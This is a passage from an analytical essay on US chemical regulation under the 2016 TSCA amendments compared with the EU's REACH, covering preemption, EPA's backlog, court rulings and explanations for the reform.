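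Whatever EPA decides, states can keep restrictions on specific chemicals that they adopted before 22 April 2016. Anything a state does under a law that was in force on 31 August 2003 also survives, including future action, so California can go on adding chemicals to its Proposition 65 list. States may also keep rules that are identical to EPA's, as long as their penalties are no heavier. Most of their air, water and waste laws survive too, unless they restrict a chemical in a way that conflicts with EPA's decision.

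When a state requests a waiver during a pause, EPA must grant it if the state's concern rests on peer-reviewed science and its rule would not unduly burden interstate commerce or cause a breach of federal law. EPA must also grant a waiver if the state had enacted its law or proposed its regulation within 18 months of the start of the priority-setting process or before the scope came out, whichever was sooner. If EPA doesn't answer within 110 days, the waiver takes effect automatically ten days later. The waiver lasts until EPA publishes the evaluation. After a final decision, EPA may grant a waiver but doesn't have to, and the state must also show compelling conditions.

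Under the 2016 law, how long a Vermont ban on the solvent in paint strippers would last depends on when the state passed it. A ban passed in 2015 would stand permanently. A ban passed in 2018 under a new state law would stand until EPA cleared the solvent or restricted it in that use. During an EPA evaluation, Vermont would need a waiver to pass a ban, or would have to wait. Once the evaluation was out, Vermont could act again, but its ban might last only until EPA's rule took effect.

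The 2016 law does not preempt victims' lawsuits. People can still sue over injuries from a chemical that EPA has found safe, and EPA's finding doesn't settle the case for either side. This addresses McGarity's warning about juries, and it denied companies the protection from a "new asbestos" that Pasquier's interviewees thought industry wanted. Botos and colleagues note that American injury law remains harsher on companies than the EU's.

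They also find that the American act overrides states less than REACH overrides member states. An EU regulation binds every member state directly, and a government that wants to restrict a registered substance generally has to seek an EU-wide restriction, apart from temporary emergency measures. The campaign group Toxic-Free Future complains in its guide to the act that Congress cut state powers too far, but concludes that states can still take the lead on many chemicals, if not most. The companies therefore got much less than the single national rule they had wanted.

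### Strictness and design

In the 2015 dissertation, Botos compared REACH with the three bipartisan bills: Lautenberg and Vitter's of 2013, Udall and Vitter's of 2015, and the 2015 House bill. None of them made industry responsible for generating data and for assessing and managing risks, as REACH does, and all of them kept the presumption that an existing chemical is safe until the government proves otherwise. The comparison did not include the Democratic bills, which would have made companies prove some chemicals safe. The 2019 article reaches the same conclusion about the act itself, finding REACH generally stricter on industry and more precautionary in its design, meaning that it more readily requires action before anyone has proved harm.

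Pasquier claims that American law moved "towards increasing stringency and broader coverage". The table supports this, since the act is stricter than the law it amended on almost every point. EPA can order tests more easily, no longer has to weigh costs in deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, and has to review old chemicals that it could previously ignore.

Pasquier and Botos and colleagues can both be right, because they make different comparisons. Pasquier compares the 2016 act with the old TSCA and asks which way the law moved, while Botos and colleagues compare it with REACH and ask whether it works the same way. A legislature can make a law much stricter, in what it demands of companies and how far it can limit what they sell, without changing its design, meaning who has to act first and what happens if nobody does.

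The 2016 act is much stricter than the old law. EPA can now get tests on the solvent from the Ohio company much faster than it once could by rule, and it has a realistic chance of banning the solvent if the tests show it is dangerous. But if EPA doesn't pick the solvent, the company can sell it next year on the same terms as in 1980, whereas under REACH the Belgian plant would have had to stop without a registration.

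According to Botos's dissertation, the methods that EPA staff use to assess new chemicals are in theory similar to the ones European companies use in their registration dossiers. The two systems can do much the same calculation, but the government does it in the United States and companies do it in Europe.

New chemicals are a partial exception, because the act also changed the design of the rules for them. A new chemical now stays off the American market until an official makes a decision about it. REACH doesn't require such a decision, so even this change is a poor match for the European system.

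Pasquier also says that REACH triggered the American change, but comparing the texts can't establish that. A stricter law fits all three explanations, since compliance costs, trade pressure and domestic complaints could each have produced one. The law's design is more revealing, because a Congress that had used REACH as its model would probably have copied some of its mechanisms. The closest equivalents in the act, the list of priorities and the fast track for persistent chemicals, draw on EPA's own Work Plan. The act also doesn't require companies to supply data before selling, which is the duty that exporters with finished REACH dossiers had most reason to want for their rivals.

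## What each system has done since 2016

The 2016 act changed the text of American law, and for a few years it also changed what EPA did. Between 2021 and 2024 the agency restricted more existing chemicals than it had in the previous forty years. Since then a court has struck down one of its main bans, EPA has begun to loosen its methods, and congressional committees have drafted legislation that would make it easier to bring new chemicals to market. Europe has loosened its approach too, and the Commission has not produced the stricter version of REACH it promised in 2020.

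### EPA against the clock

EPA has at most three and a half years to evaluate a chemical, including any extension. The first ten evaluations began in December 2016, so they were due by June 2020 at the latest. EPA finished its evaluation of methylene chloride, a common paint-stripping solvent, that month and the other nine by January 2021.

The next batch went much worse. In December 2019 EPA gave 20 more chemicals high priority, which meant it had to finish evaluating them by June 2023 at the latest. It missed that deadline for all 20, and the first evaluation, of a flame retardant called TCEP, came out in September 2024. EPA had finished ten of the 20 by the end of June 2026, according to the list of evaluations in the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). After a lawsuit, the agency agreed in court to finish the other ten by 31 December 2026, but as of June it had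 published full drafts for only three of them, and it has asked for extensions before.

EPA has finished evaluating 22 chemicals in ten years, or about two a year, including two plastic softeners that manufacturers asked it to evaluate. The statutory minimum works out to about seven a year. EPA has added only five high-priority chemicals since 2019, all in December 2024, which is too few to replace the ones it finished. In mid-2026 it had 15 high-priority evaluations under way, while the law requires 20.

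Restrictions lag further behind. EPA has a year after finding an unreasonable risk to propose a rule and two years to issue a final one. In June 2026, fourteen chemicals had a finished evaluation but no proposed rule, and EPA had missed the deadline to propose one for about half of them. One of the fourteen was the old asbestos still in buildings, for which EPA now plans to propose a rule by June 2027. The oldest case is HBCD, a flame retardant that EPA evaluated in September 2020. The proposal was due in 2021, but EPA's latest agenda lists it for September 2026.

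### Ten restricted chemicals

Even so, the record is better than it was before 2016. In *What the "New TSCA" Has Accomplished*, Marrapese, Watson and Amick (2026) count ten existing chemicals that EPA has regulated since then. For the previous forty years, they count only one final, enforceable rule on an existing chemical, the rule on PCBs. GAO's looser count for that period was five chemicals. Five of the ten regulated since 2016 were the persistent chemicals on the fast track. The other five went through the full process, and EPA issued all of those rules in 2024. Opponents have challenged all five rules in court, along with the revised rule on one of the persistent chemicals, decaBDE.

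| Chemical | What the rule does | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile asbestos | Bans the remaining ongoing uses | In force; the Fifth Circuit dismissed all challenges in November |
| Methylene chloride | Banned 40 of 53 uses | The Fifth Circuit struck it down in September |
| Trichloroethylene | Bans 52 of 54 uses | Before the Third Circuit; EPA is reconsidering it |
| Perchloroethylene | Bans all consumer and many commercial uses | Lawsuit on hold while EPA revises the rule |
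| Carbon tetrachloride | Mainly limits workers' exposure | Lawsuit on hold while EPA revises the rule |
| DecaBDE | Restricts a persistent flame retardant | In force; the Ninth Circuit told EPA in May to consider going further |

The Fifth Circuit, which issued the 1991 asbestos ruling, heard the first two big cases under the new law. On 15 September 2026 the court threw out the methylene chloride rule and the risk finding behind it. EPA had told the judges in May 2025 that it would no longer defend two of its earlier positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

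According to Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, the court found that EPA should have judged each use of the solvent separately instead of making a single finding for the whole chemical. The court also found no adequate evidence for EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment, and it read the act's instruction to regulate "to the extent necessary" as a limit on how far EPA could go. EPA had set an eight-hour exposure limit of 2 parts per million, while OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, allows 25.

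In 2016 Congress dropped the "least burdensome" test but kept the requirement of "substantial evidence", which was enough to defeat a second rule. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), a law firm's analysis of the ruling, interprets it to mean that EPA needs a robust justification before it discounts any information in its record. That will be a heavy burden for an agency years behind on its evaluations.

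The asbestos ban fared better. On 19 November the same court dismissed every challenge because none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that gives them the right to sue. The ACC and three state chemical associations thought the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups thought it did not go far enough (Engelhardt 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*). This is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal (Gelman 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). But the judges never considered whether EPA had justified the ban, so the ruling does not help the agency defend its next one.

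The Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, has leaned the other way, holding in the decaBDE case that EPA had failed to justify leaving out waste, recycling and sewage sludge. The Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, has yet to decide the case over EPA's rule on trichloroethylene, a degreasing solvent that can cause cancer. *Labor unions U-turn on chemical solvent case* (Borst, 2026) reports that two unions that had attacked the rule as too weak dropped their challenge in March 2026 but stayed in the case to oppose industry. In August a group of states filed a brief defending EPA's decision to target the risk of trichloroethylene as a whole (California Attorney General, 2026). If the Third Circuit agrees with the states, two appeals courts will have read the same words of the act in opposite ways.

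In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit also slightly narrowed EPA's power over new uses of chemicals when it cancelled two orders against Inhance, whose process for treating plastic containers created PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Appeals Court Holds EPA Exceeded Authority Under Section 5 of TSCA* (2024), EPA had called the process a "significant new use" because the agency hadn't known about it, and the court rejected that reading.

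In the bargain behind the 2016 act, companies accepted higher fees in return for relief from state laws. A final federal rule displaces state restrictions only while it is in force. When the industry got the methylene chloride rule struck down, it also lost the preemption that came with it, so states are free to restrict the solvent again. Marrapese and colleagues concede that "the promise of preemption has yet to materialize".

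### New chemicals in the queue

Companies with a new chemical now have to wait for EPA's decision, which often comes months, and sometimes years, after the 90-day deadline. On 1 June 2026 the agency had 571 submissions waiting, down from 584 in January.

New chemicals that complete EPA review now face far more regulation than before. Marrapese and colleagues report that, by EPA's count, the agency has imposed conditions on 1,087 new chemicals since 2016 and prohibited 23, and companies have withdrawn another 491. Together these make up about two-thirds of all the notices companies filed. In the first fifteen years of the old law, EPA took action on about a tenth of notices. In the first half of 2026, EPA cleared only 13 new substances without conditions, and two of those were microorganisms.

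As a result, EPA has completed an average of 142 of these reviews a year since 2021, down from well over a thousand a year under the old law. Companies' complaints about the delay are fair, but a good part of it arose because Congress replaced a notification system with an approval system without giving EPA the staff to run it.

### What counts as a risk

EPA wrote general rules for its chemical evaluations in 2017, rewrote them in 2024, and is now rewriting them again. The recurring questions are whether to judge a chemical as a whole or use by use, whether EPA may leave some uses out, and whether to assume that workers wear protective equipment.

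The Biden administration's version, EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2024), took the stricter position on each question. EPA would make one finding for the whole chemical, cover every use it could identify, and not assume that workers wear respirators. In September 2025 the Trump administration proposed to reverse all three. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, another client note, adds that the proposal would let EPA leave out routes of exposure that it thinks unlikely to cause unreasonable risk. EPA first aimed to finish the new rule in April 2026, then in July.

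Whether EPA counts protective equipment can decide a case. Suppose workers who clean metal with the Ohio company's solvent breathe air containing 20 parts per million, and EPA regards anything above 5 as an unreasonable risk. A respirator cuts what they inhale to a tenth, or 2 parts per million. Under the 2024 rules, EPA ignores the respirator, finds an unreasonable risk and has to regulate. Under the proposal, it can count the respirator and may find no unreasonable risk. Marrapese and colleagues point out that it is then unclear whether EPA would have to require the respirator or could leave that use out of its rule. If EPA left it out, workers would depend on their employer and OSHA for the protection that justified the finding.

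In its evaluation of 1,3-butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, EPA found risks to workers in 11 uses when it did not count protective equipment. EPA stressed at the time that such equipment can reduce those risks, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene*. The firm expects the new rules to be in place before EPA decides what to do about the chemical.

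The Fifth Circuit's ruling helps the administration because the court read the act much as the 2025 proposal does on separate uses and said that EPA needs evidence to assume workers go unprotected. A later administration that wants to restore the 2024 approach will have to overcome that opinion.

### The drafts of 2026 and the fee deadline

EPA's authority to collect fees was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, and Republican-led committees in both chambers used the renewal to draft amendments to the act. Both drafts would keep the act's core but demand less of companies than current law does.

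The House committee released its draft on 15 January and held a hearing a week later. The draft would require EPA to find that an unreasonable risk is "more likely than not" to occur, and to record when and why a new-chemical review runs past 90 days. It would also give priority to chemicals that strengthen critical supply chains. The Senate committee released its draft, which focuses on new chemicals, on 26 February. It would sort them into four tiers of review, let EPA accredit outside assessors to do part of the work, and ease review of some substances that a company makes in amounts below 500 kilograms a year. It would also tighten some limits on PFAS and persistent chemicals. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, says that the Senate draft leaves the rules on existing chemicals and preemption mostly unchanged, even though states keep adding restrictions.

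One idea in this round of drafting is for EPA to give faster approval to chemicals that certain other countries have already cleared, which would give foreign regulators a direct part in American law. This is close to the reverse of the California effect, because a decision abroad would become a reason for less scrutiny at home. Much would depend on what counts as "cleared". A REACH registration would be weak grounds for skipping a review, since it doesn't mean that an official has read the file.

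Neither draft had become a bill by June. In September, a stopgap spending law extended the fee authority only to 11 December 2026. Bergeson writes that, with the midterm elections approaching, Congress chose to postpone the amendments.

The Democrats then won both houses in November. Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees, partly because they bring in revenue, but probably without wider changes to the act. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January expires, and the next committee chairs will be Democrats, who have less reason to revive the Republican drafts. But they have reason to want the fees, since committees were already considering cuts to EPA's funding in June.

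### What REACH has produced

The European system has met its main deadlines, mostly because they applied to companies. By the last registration date, 31 May 2018, companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations covering 21,551 substances. There are now more than 100,000 registrations, for roughly 23,000 substances. These totals aren't directly comparable with EPA's 22 evaluations, because an EPA evaluation is an official judgment on a chemical, while a REACH dossier is a company's own account of one.

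Despite REACH's rule of "no data, no market," companies could sell substances for years with incomplete dossiers. In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that about a third of the dossiers it checked on the largest-volume substances fell short of the data requirements in at least one area. Two years later the EU raised the share of dossiers that ECHA must check from 5 percent to 20 percent.

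The EU has done more on restrictions than the United States, though also slowly. By the end of 2025, the candidate list of substances of very high concern had about 250 entries and the authorisation list had 59. The list of restrictions has more than 70 entries, many carried over from older directives. Since 2016 the EU has added limits on substances including intentionally added microplastics, formaldehyde in consumer goods, and diisocyanates (which cause asthma in workers who make or spray polyurethane). In January 2023, five governments proposed restricting PFAS, some 10,000 substances, as a group. ECHA's committees were still reviewing the proposal three years later.

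Authorisation has disappointed both companies, which find the applications costly, and campaigners, who object that the Commission almost always grants them. In April 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a broad authorisation for chromium trioxide, a carcinogen that metal platers use, partly because the Commission had approved it without adequate information on exposure and alternatives. The Commission then asked ECHA to design a restriction to replace authorisation for chromium trioxide and related compounds. That puts the burden of proof back on the authorities for one of the best-known substances on the authorisation list, which is closer to how TSCA works.

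### The revision that kept slipping

In October 2020 the Commission announced a chemicals strategy that would have made REACH much stricter. Companies would have had to register some polymers, which the Commission had exempted in 2003, and supply more data on small-volume substances. The strategy would also have banned whole classes of hazardous chemicals from consumer products unless their use was essential to society. The Commission planned to publish a bill in 2022, then postponed it to the end of 2023 and missed that date too.

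By then energy prices had risen sharply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, European chemical plants were closing, and political attention had turned to competitiveness. The Commission that took office in December 2024 kept the revision on its programme but described its purpose as simplification and set a new date at the end of 2025. In September 2025 the Commission's internal review board rejected the impact assessment, and the date slipped again. The Commission still had no bill in March 2026, when Weizman reported that officials were thinking of changing REACH without the Parliament. They would do this by rewriting the technical annexes, which is quicker than a full revision but makes it harder to add big new duties such as polymer registration.

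The Commission moved faster when it was removing obligations. In July 2025 it proposed a chemicals package as part of a wider simplification drive that also covered its AI rules. The package would relax new labelling requirements, give cosmetics makers more time and wider exemptions for some carcinogens, and drop extra REACH registration duties for ingredients in fertilisers. The Commission estimated savings of €363 million a year. By November the Parliament and the member states had agreed to delay the labelling rules until 2028. In December the Commission proposed closing a public database of products that contain substances of very high concern.

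The EU and US systems are both moving towards lighter rules at about the same time, but there is little sign that either is copying the other. The EU is responding to factory closures, while the American changes come from a new administration, a hostile court and a backlog. The two systems converged somewhat in practice between 2021 and 2024, when EPA banned chemicals that Europe had long restricted, but part of that convergence has already disappeared. The designs of the two laws remain as far apart as they were in 2016, because neither the American drafts nor the European proposals would change who has to produce data on an old chemical before it can be sold.

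### One solvent, two outcomes

The comparison can get odd, as it does for methylene chloride, a solvent whose vapour can kill people who strip paint in closed rooms. Since 2012, an EU restriction has kept paint strippers containing it away from consumers and most tradespeople, though a member state may let trained professionals use them. Factories can still use them if they meet conditions on ventilation and equipment. The EU has done little else about the solvent. It doesn't require authorisation for its use, and its indicative limit for workplace air is 100 parts per million over eight hours.

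EPA banned consumer paint strippers containing methylene chloride in 2019. Its 2024 rule went much further, setting a limit of 2 parts per million, fifty times stricter than the European one, and banning uses that the EU has never restricted. For about two years the United States had, on paper, the tougher law. The September ruling ended the 2024 rule, but the narrower 2019 ban should survive because it was a separate rule. A contractor in Ohio can now strip a customer's bathtub with methylene chloride, which is generally illegal in Belgium.

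## Which explanation the evidence favours

Since 2016 the EU and the US have changed their systems for their own reasons, and neither has shown much interest in copying the other. The 2016 act is harder to explain, because REACH and American complaints about TSCA both put pressure on Congress in the same years. But the three explanations make different predictions about who wanted a new law, what they wanted in it, and when.

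| Explanation | Who should have asked | What they should have asked for | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs | Exporters that had paid for REACH dossiers | A duty on every company to supply data before selling | As the REACH deadlines passed, whoever ran Congress |
| Trade pressure | European officials, or American exporters afraid of losing the market | A law that Europe would accept as good enough | Before a deadline, or during trade talks |
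| Domestic politics | Companies facing state laws and retailers' bans; campaigners who wanted a stronger EPA | Preemption for companies, new powers for EPA | When Congress offered terms both could accept |

The domestic politics explanation fits the record best. Trade pressure fits it worst, since the EU never asked for a stricter TSCA and American exporters kept selling in Europe under the old law. The cost explanation needs closer examination because most people have it in mind when they predict that American law will follow European law.

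### What exporters asked for

Heyen directly tested whether American producers were pushing for rules like the EU's, as the California effect requires. The study examined what the industry told Congress between 2009 and 2011, including testimony from the ACC, Dow, DuPont, the refiners' association and SOCMA, which represents makers of specialty chemicals. Heyen also questioned Dow's director for US chemicals management policy by e-mail in the summer of 2011.

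US industry opposed a REACH-style duty to supply data on every chemical. The American Chemistry Council wanted EPA to pick out the chemicals that mattered most and work on those, and the food and cleaning-product associations agreed. The head of the soap and detergent makers' association, whose members badly wanted relief from retailers' bans, advised Americans, "don't do what Europe did".

SOCMA is a useful part of the sample because its members, mostly small or medium-sized firms that usually export, faced the highest REACH costs per tonne and had the most reason to resent rivals who paid nothing. But few can have paid much by 2011, because the deadlines for smaller volumes were still to come.

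Heyen concluded that REACH had some influence in the United States but had not, or not yet, set off a California effect, because the business case was too weak. One reason is that REACH cost each company little. The Commission estimated the cost at about 0.05 percent of the industry's turnover, or 2 percent of its profit. Large exporters also competed mainly with other large exporters that were already paying the same costs, so an American law would not have changed the competition between them.

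The remaining reason is that many of an American company's products fall outside REACH. Suppose the Ohio company makes ten high-volume chemicals and ships two of them to Germany, while its Indiana rival makes the same ten and exports none. Each registration file costs €210,000. If Congress passed an American REACH:

- the Ohio company would need files on the other eight, for €1.68 million;
- the Indiana company would need all ten, for €2.1 million.

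The Ohio company would spend €1.68 million to gain an edge of €420,000. If it already exported nine of the ten, it would spend €210,000 to gain an edge of €1.89 million, and lobbying for the law would make much more sense. Most American chemical output never went to Europe, so the first case was probably typical.

Heyen's method is limited because most of the evidence is public testimony, and a trade association can only say in public what its members will tolerate. A company that wanted its rivals to pay more would hardly say so to a Senate committee. The Dow e-mails are less guarded than testimony, but they come from one company, and a Dow official wrote them for publication. The study also ends before the first bipartisan bill.

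The later record still doesn't support the California effect. DuPont's 2013 testimony was about states and customers. In 2026 Dow, which once seemed the American company most likely to want a REACH at home, was still not asking for one. According to Manufacturing Dive, its head of regulatory advocacy, Kari Mavian, complained of "flip-flops and policy changes" from one administration to the next and thought Congress might need to give EPA more direction on what it meant in the 2016 law.

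### When industry moved

If compliance costs had changed what exporters wanted, their support for a strict law should have grown as they paid those costs. The ACC published its principles in August 2009, while its members were preparing for the first REACH deadline, and Pasquier reads them as a sign that companies had grown comfortable with stricter rules. But by then Democrats held the White House and both houses of Congress, and any competent trade association would have prepared for legislation, so the timing fits either explanation.

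Events in the summer of 2010 are better evidence for distinguishing the explanations, because exporters whose first REACH dossiers were nearly finished still opposed the Democratic bills. Industry supported legislation in 2013, once Republicans held the House and the bill had a milder safety standard and no general duty to supply data. That bill was introduced in the same month as the second REACH deadline, but its milder terms make the timing weaker evidence for the cost explanation.

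Pasquier, who accepts that industry was waiting for a more favourable Congress, probably overstates how easily the Democratic bill could have passed with industry's consent. By the time Waxman introduced the bill in July 2010, the Democrats had lost the sixtieth Senate seat they needed to overcome a filibuster.

An exporter could have wanted the data duty and still opposed the Democratic bills, because the bills went beyond REACH in some ways. Above all, they counted exposure from every source of a chemical, which no company's European dossier would have covered. But such an exporter should have proposed keeping the duty and dropping the rest. The ACC's principles offered EPA information only "to the extent necessary" for its evaluations, and Heyen found nobody in the industry pressing for more.

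### The offer that campaigners refused

Industry first put forward something closer to REACH in 2015. Major industry associations had supported a panel of experts, which came to favour having companies generate the data and assess the risks of chemicals that EPA named as priorities. John Graham included the idea in a speech, and the ACC at first promoted it. Graham was an unlikely person to borrow from Europe. According to the biographical note in Abelkop and Graham, he headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2001 to 2006, while the Bush administration was campaigning against REACH.

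Pasquier calls it ironic that Boxer and Denison killed this plan, which was more like REACH than the bipartisan bill was and arguably harder on industry. Denison had spent years negotiating over EPA's voluntary testing programme, so he had some experience of how companies act when testing isn't compulsory.

Like REACH, the plan would have shifted the work of assessing chemicals from the government to companies. But it would not have adopted REACH's rule that companies must supply data before they can sell a chemical, because EPA would still have chosen which chemicals to list, and companies would have had no obligations for the others.

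That also makes the plan a poor way to burden rivals. EPA was mostly concerned with chemicals made in bulk, and the big exporters made many of those themselves. The ACC was more likely attracted by control over the science. A company that writes the risk assessment chooses the studies and assumptions behind it, and EPA has to argue with the result.

The episode helps explain why Congress never came near an American REACH. Industry was willing to write risk assessments but not to supply data before selling chemicals, while campaigners wanted the data but opposed letting companies interpret it. REACH requires companies to do both, and each requirement had a powerful opponent in Washington. EPA didn't want the combination either. Its principles did not mention registering every chemical, and Pasquier found few supporters in the agency for shifting the burden to industry.

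### Countries that copied REACH and countries that did not

If access to the European market pushes governments towards European law, the countries that sell most to Europe should have copied REACH most closely. Pasquier's survey, with a few additions, allows a rough comparison.

| | What it did | Old chemicals | Economic ties to the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Act of 2013, in force from 2015 | Companies register from one tonne a year | Sells manufactured goods to Europe; imports more chemicals than it exports |
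| Taiwan | Registration rules, 2019 | Companies register | Much like South Korea's |
| Turkey | Regulation of 2017 | Companies register, much as under REACH | Closely integrated |
| China | New-chemical rules in 2010, wider rules from 2021 | No universal registration as of 2022 | Sells Europe large volumes of manufactured goods |
| Japan | Amendments of 2009 | Companies report volumes and uses; government chooses what to assess | Large exporter of manufactured goods |
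| Canada | Act of 1999, plan of 2006 | Government sorts the whole list and assesses the worrying part | Trades mainly with the United States |
| United States | Act of 2016 | EPA ranks chemicals and orders data | Sells about 6 percent of its chemical output to the EU |

Among the large industrial economies, South Korea has copied REACH most closely. Its act, nicknamed K-REACH, adopts REACH's overall framework and requires makers and importers to supply the data, as Gorsen and Hong (2013) explain in *How Much of What You Know About EU REACH Will Help*. When Korea told the WTO committee of its plans, the United States criticised them and the EU praised them.

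Exports to Europe are clearly part of the reason. Korean electronics makers had already had to comply with the EU's ban on lead and other substances in their products, and their supply chains often end in Europe. Korea was also a net importer of chemicals, so foreign suppliers would bear part of the cost of registration. In the United States, which makes most of its own chemicals, the cost of the same law would fall mainly on domestic producers. That difference may matter as much as exports do.

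But Korea had its own reasons for reform. Biedenkopf (2013), in *Assessing Possibilities for Enhanced EU-South Korea Cooperation on Chemical Regulation*, notes that the country had amended its chemicals law five times between 2004 and 2008, before drafting the larger reform. Sasso (2013), in *Public pressure gets the job done*, credits the law's passage to a domestic scandal over a chemical that Koreans had used in household humidifiers. The scandal can't explain the law's design, however. EDF reports that the government released its REACH-like draft in February 2011, and Korean authorities linked the humidifier products to lung injuries only later that year. So Korea took the law's text from REACH, and the scandal brought enough votes to pass it.

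Korea has since had to deal with REACH's practical problems too. Companies registering the same substance must do so jointly, and they quarrel over who pays. According to Enviliance's *South Korea Promulgates Latest Revision of K-REACH*, the government revised the act in November 2025 to add rules on cost-sharing and mediation. The law doesn't seem to have done the damage that opponents of an American REACH predicted. Lee (2026), in *Evaluating the Regulatory Impacts of Chemicals Laws on South Korean Manufacturing*, found a limited effect on manufacturing as a whole and a short-term rise in research spending, though some regions lost out.

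Japan also exports heavily, but it did not copy REACH. Its chemicals law dates from 1973, three years before TSCA. Amendments in 2009 made companies report on the chemicals they make or import, which EDF's *Ripples of REACH* (2011) counts among the European law's effects abroad. But unlike under REACH, the government assesses the risks. *Chemical Risk Assessment under the Chemical Substances Control Law in Japan* (Hirai, 2012) describes how it screens chemicals in general use, then studies the ones that look worrying more closely. The legal scholar Yoshiko Naiki, whom Pasquier cites, found Japan's system closer to Canada's than to Europe's, partly because industry helped to shape it.

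Japan's Ministry of the Environment gave reasons for the reform that had little to do with European customers. Many older chemicals had never been assessed. Japanese law was also stricter than the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, about exceptions for uses such as semiconductors and fire-fighting foam, so the reform was partly meant to loosen a rule. The ministry's timeline lists REACH after the treaty and the 2002 World Summit, where governments agreed to minimise the harm from chemicals by 2020.

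REACH cannot have been the original cause of Canada's review of existing chemicals. Canada's 1999 act, passed two years before the Commission published its strategy paper, required the government to sort the roughly 23,000 chemicals already on the market. Officials finished in 2006, having found about 4,300 that needed further assessment, 500 of them urgently. The government announced its plan for dealing with them on 8 December, the same month the EU adopted REACH. Canada was carrying out its own statute, though Pasquier treats the plan as a response to REACH.

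Dependence on Europe therefore explains some of the pattern. It fits Korea, Taiwan and Turkey, though Turkey is also a candidate for EU membership, which gives it a reason to copy European law that no other country in the table has. It doesn't fit Japan or China. Pasquier suggests that enforcement history also mattered, because countries with long-established environmental enforcement adapted what they had, while countries with weaker traditions found it easier to adopt a whole system from abroad. That would group the United States with Japan and Canada, which fits the evidence of its 2016 act. Seven cases are too few to separate the two factors, and the second doesn't easily explain Korea, which had repeatedly amended its old law.

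Canada already offered the world an alternative to REACH, which seems to weaken the idea that American industry wanted reform in order to provide one. Abelkop and Graham note that Canada and the EU were each urging other countries to adopt their programmes. The 2016 act's system of ranking old chemicals and having the government assess the priority ones is also closer to Canada's programme than to anything in REACH. Congress need not have copied Canada, though, because EPA had its own Work Plan to build on.

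### A stimulus without being a model

Heyen's finding of "some influence" but no California effect leaves room for a more modest claim, that REACH helped to start American reform without shaping its content. There is good evidence for part of this. In 2008 Denison was already arguing that Europe had faced up to tens of thousands of untested chemicals, and Michael Walls of the ACC was complaining that people had come to see REACH as the "gold standard", which suggests the comparison was hurting the industry's case.

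The lawmakers who mattered most saw REACH as a model to avoid. At a hearing in December 2009, Inhofe said that the Democratic approach would force EPA to adopt the precautionary principle, which he "adamantly" opposed. In February 2011, Vitter called a policy modelled on REACH unacceptable and a threat to innovation. Two years later, Vitter negotiated the bill that became the act, and Inhofe later chaired the committee that advanced it. The act's limit on priority-setting tests is consistent with that view.

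Almost any reform after 2006 would fit the description of REACH as a stimulus, so the claim needs a test it could fail. If fear of an American REACH led companies to negotiate, they should have lost interest once the threat ended. It ended in November 2010, when Republicans won the House, and even before then no Democratic bill had proposed universal registration. Yet companies kept negotiating for another five and a half years and agreed to pay higher fees. State laws explain that persistence much better, since states kept passing them regardless of who controlled Congress. Fear of REACH can help explain why the ACC published its principles in 2009, but not much of what happened after 2010.

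Sachs had proposed a different stimulus, in which mandatory disclosure of chemical risks in Europe would fill gaps in American knowledge and build support for reform. The dates count against this explanation too, because the first large batch of dossiers reached ECHA in November 2010, after the ACC had published its principles and Lautenberg and Waxman had introduced their bills. The European data may have helped later, but it came too late to start the process.

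REACH may also have influenced Congress through the states. Heyen cites a 2008 Maine law on toxic chemicals in toys and the law behind California's rule on safer alternatives. Both followed soon after REACH, and European authorisation also encourages the search for safer alternatives. If legislators in Maine or California borrowed from REACH, some of the pressure on Congress that looks domestic began in Europe. This is the best remaining argument for REACH's importance, and it deserves more research. But it can't explain most of the state pressure, because Proposition 65 is twenty years older than REACH and many of the state laws only restricted mercury, lead or flame retardants.

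### Reform without REACH

If the EU had kept its old directives instead of adopting REACH, TSCA would still have failed on asbestos, Proposition 65 would still have been changing products nationwide, and Walmart would still have been questioning its suppliers. Marrapese and colleagues link the momentum for reform to the spread of state laws. Issues in Science and Technology describes the final bargain as more power for EPA alongside more federal power over the states, and neither part required a European law.

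Without REACH, Congress would therefore probably still have amended TSCA at some point, and in much the same way. The timing is less certain. Denison and other campaigners would have lacked their best example of a strict law that a large economy could live with, and the companies that favoured reform would have had a weaker argument against colleagues who preferred to block it. If the private talks had begun two or three years later, reform might have been delayed until the Trump administration, when Democrats had less reason to trust EPA with power over the states.

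The final passage depended on Lautenberg agreeing to work with Vitter in the last months of his life, and on Udall taking over when Gillibrand declined. Boxer's loss of the committee chair also mattered. Because small things could have changed the outcome, REACH could have made the difference without being an especially large cause, and so could several other things.

REACH may even have made a general data requirement harder to pass by giving opponents a foreign example to criticise. In 1994 GAO could suggest such a requirement as a practical repair to an American statute. After 2006 any such proposal looked European, and Vitter and Inhofe could attack it as an import. Nobody can show that Congress would have accepted the idea without REACH, and the ACC would have fought it anyway.

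### What would settle it

The ACC's internal papers from 2008 to 2013 would help most in deciding between the explanations. Pasquier's interviewees describe a struggle between members who wanted to block reform and members who wanted to shape it, but they were recalling it years later and most had been on the winning side. Board minutes, or a survey of members from before the ten principles, could show whether the companies with the most business in Europe led the change. A memo estimating what an American data rule would cost firms that didn't export would be strong evidence for the California effect. If the papers are mainly about Walmart and the state of California, the California effect is ruled out as an explanation.

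Notes from the private talks between companies and environmental groups, if any exist, would be nearly as valuable because they might show whether anyone proposed REACH-style registration and who turned it down.

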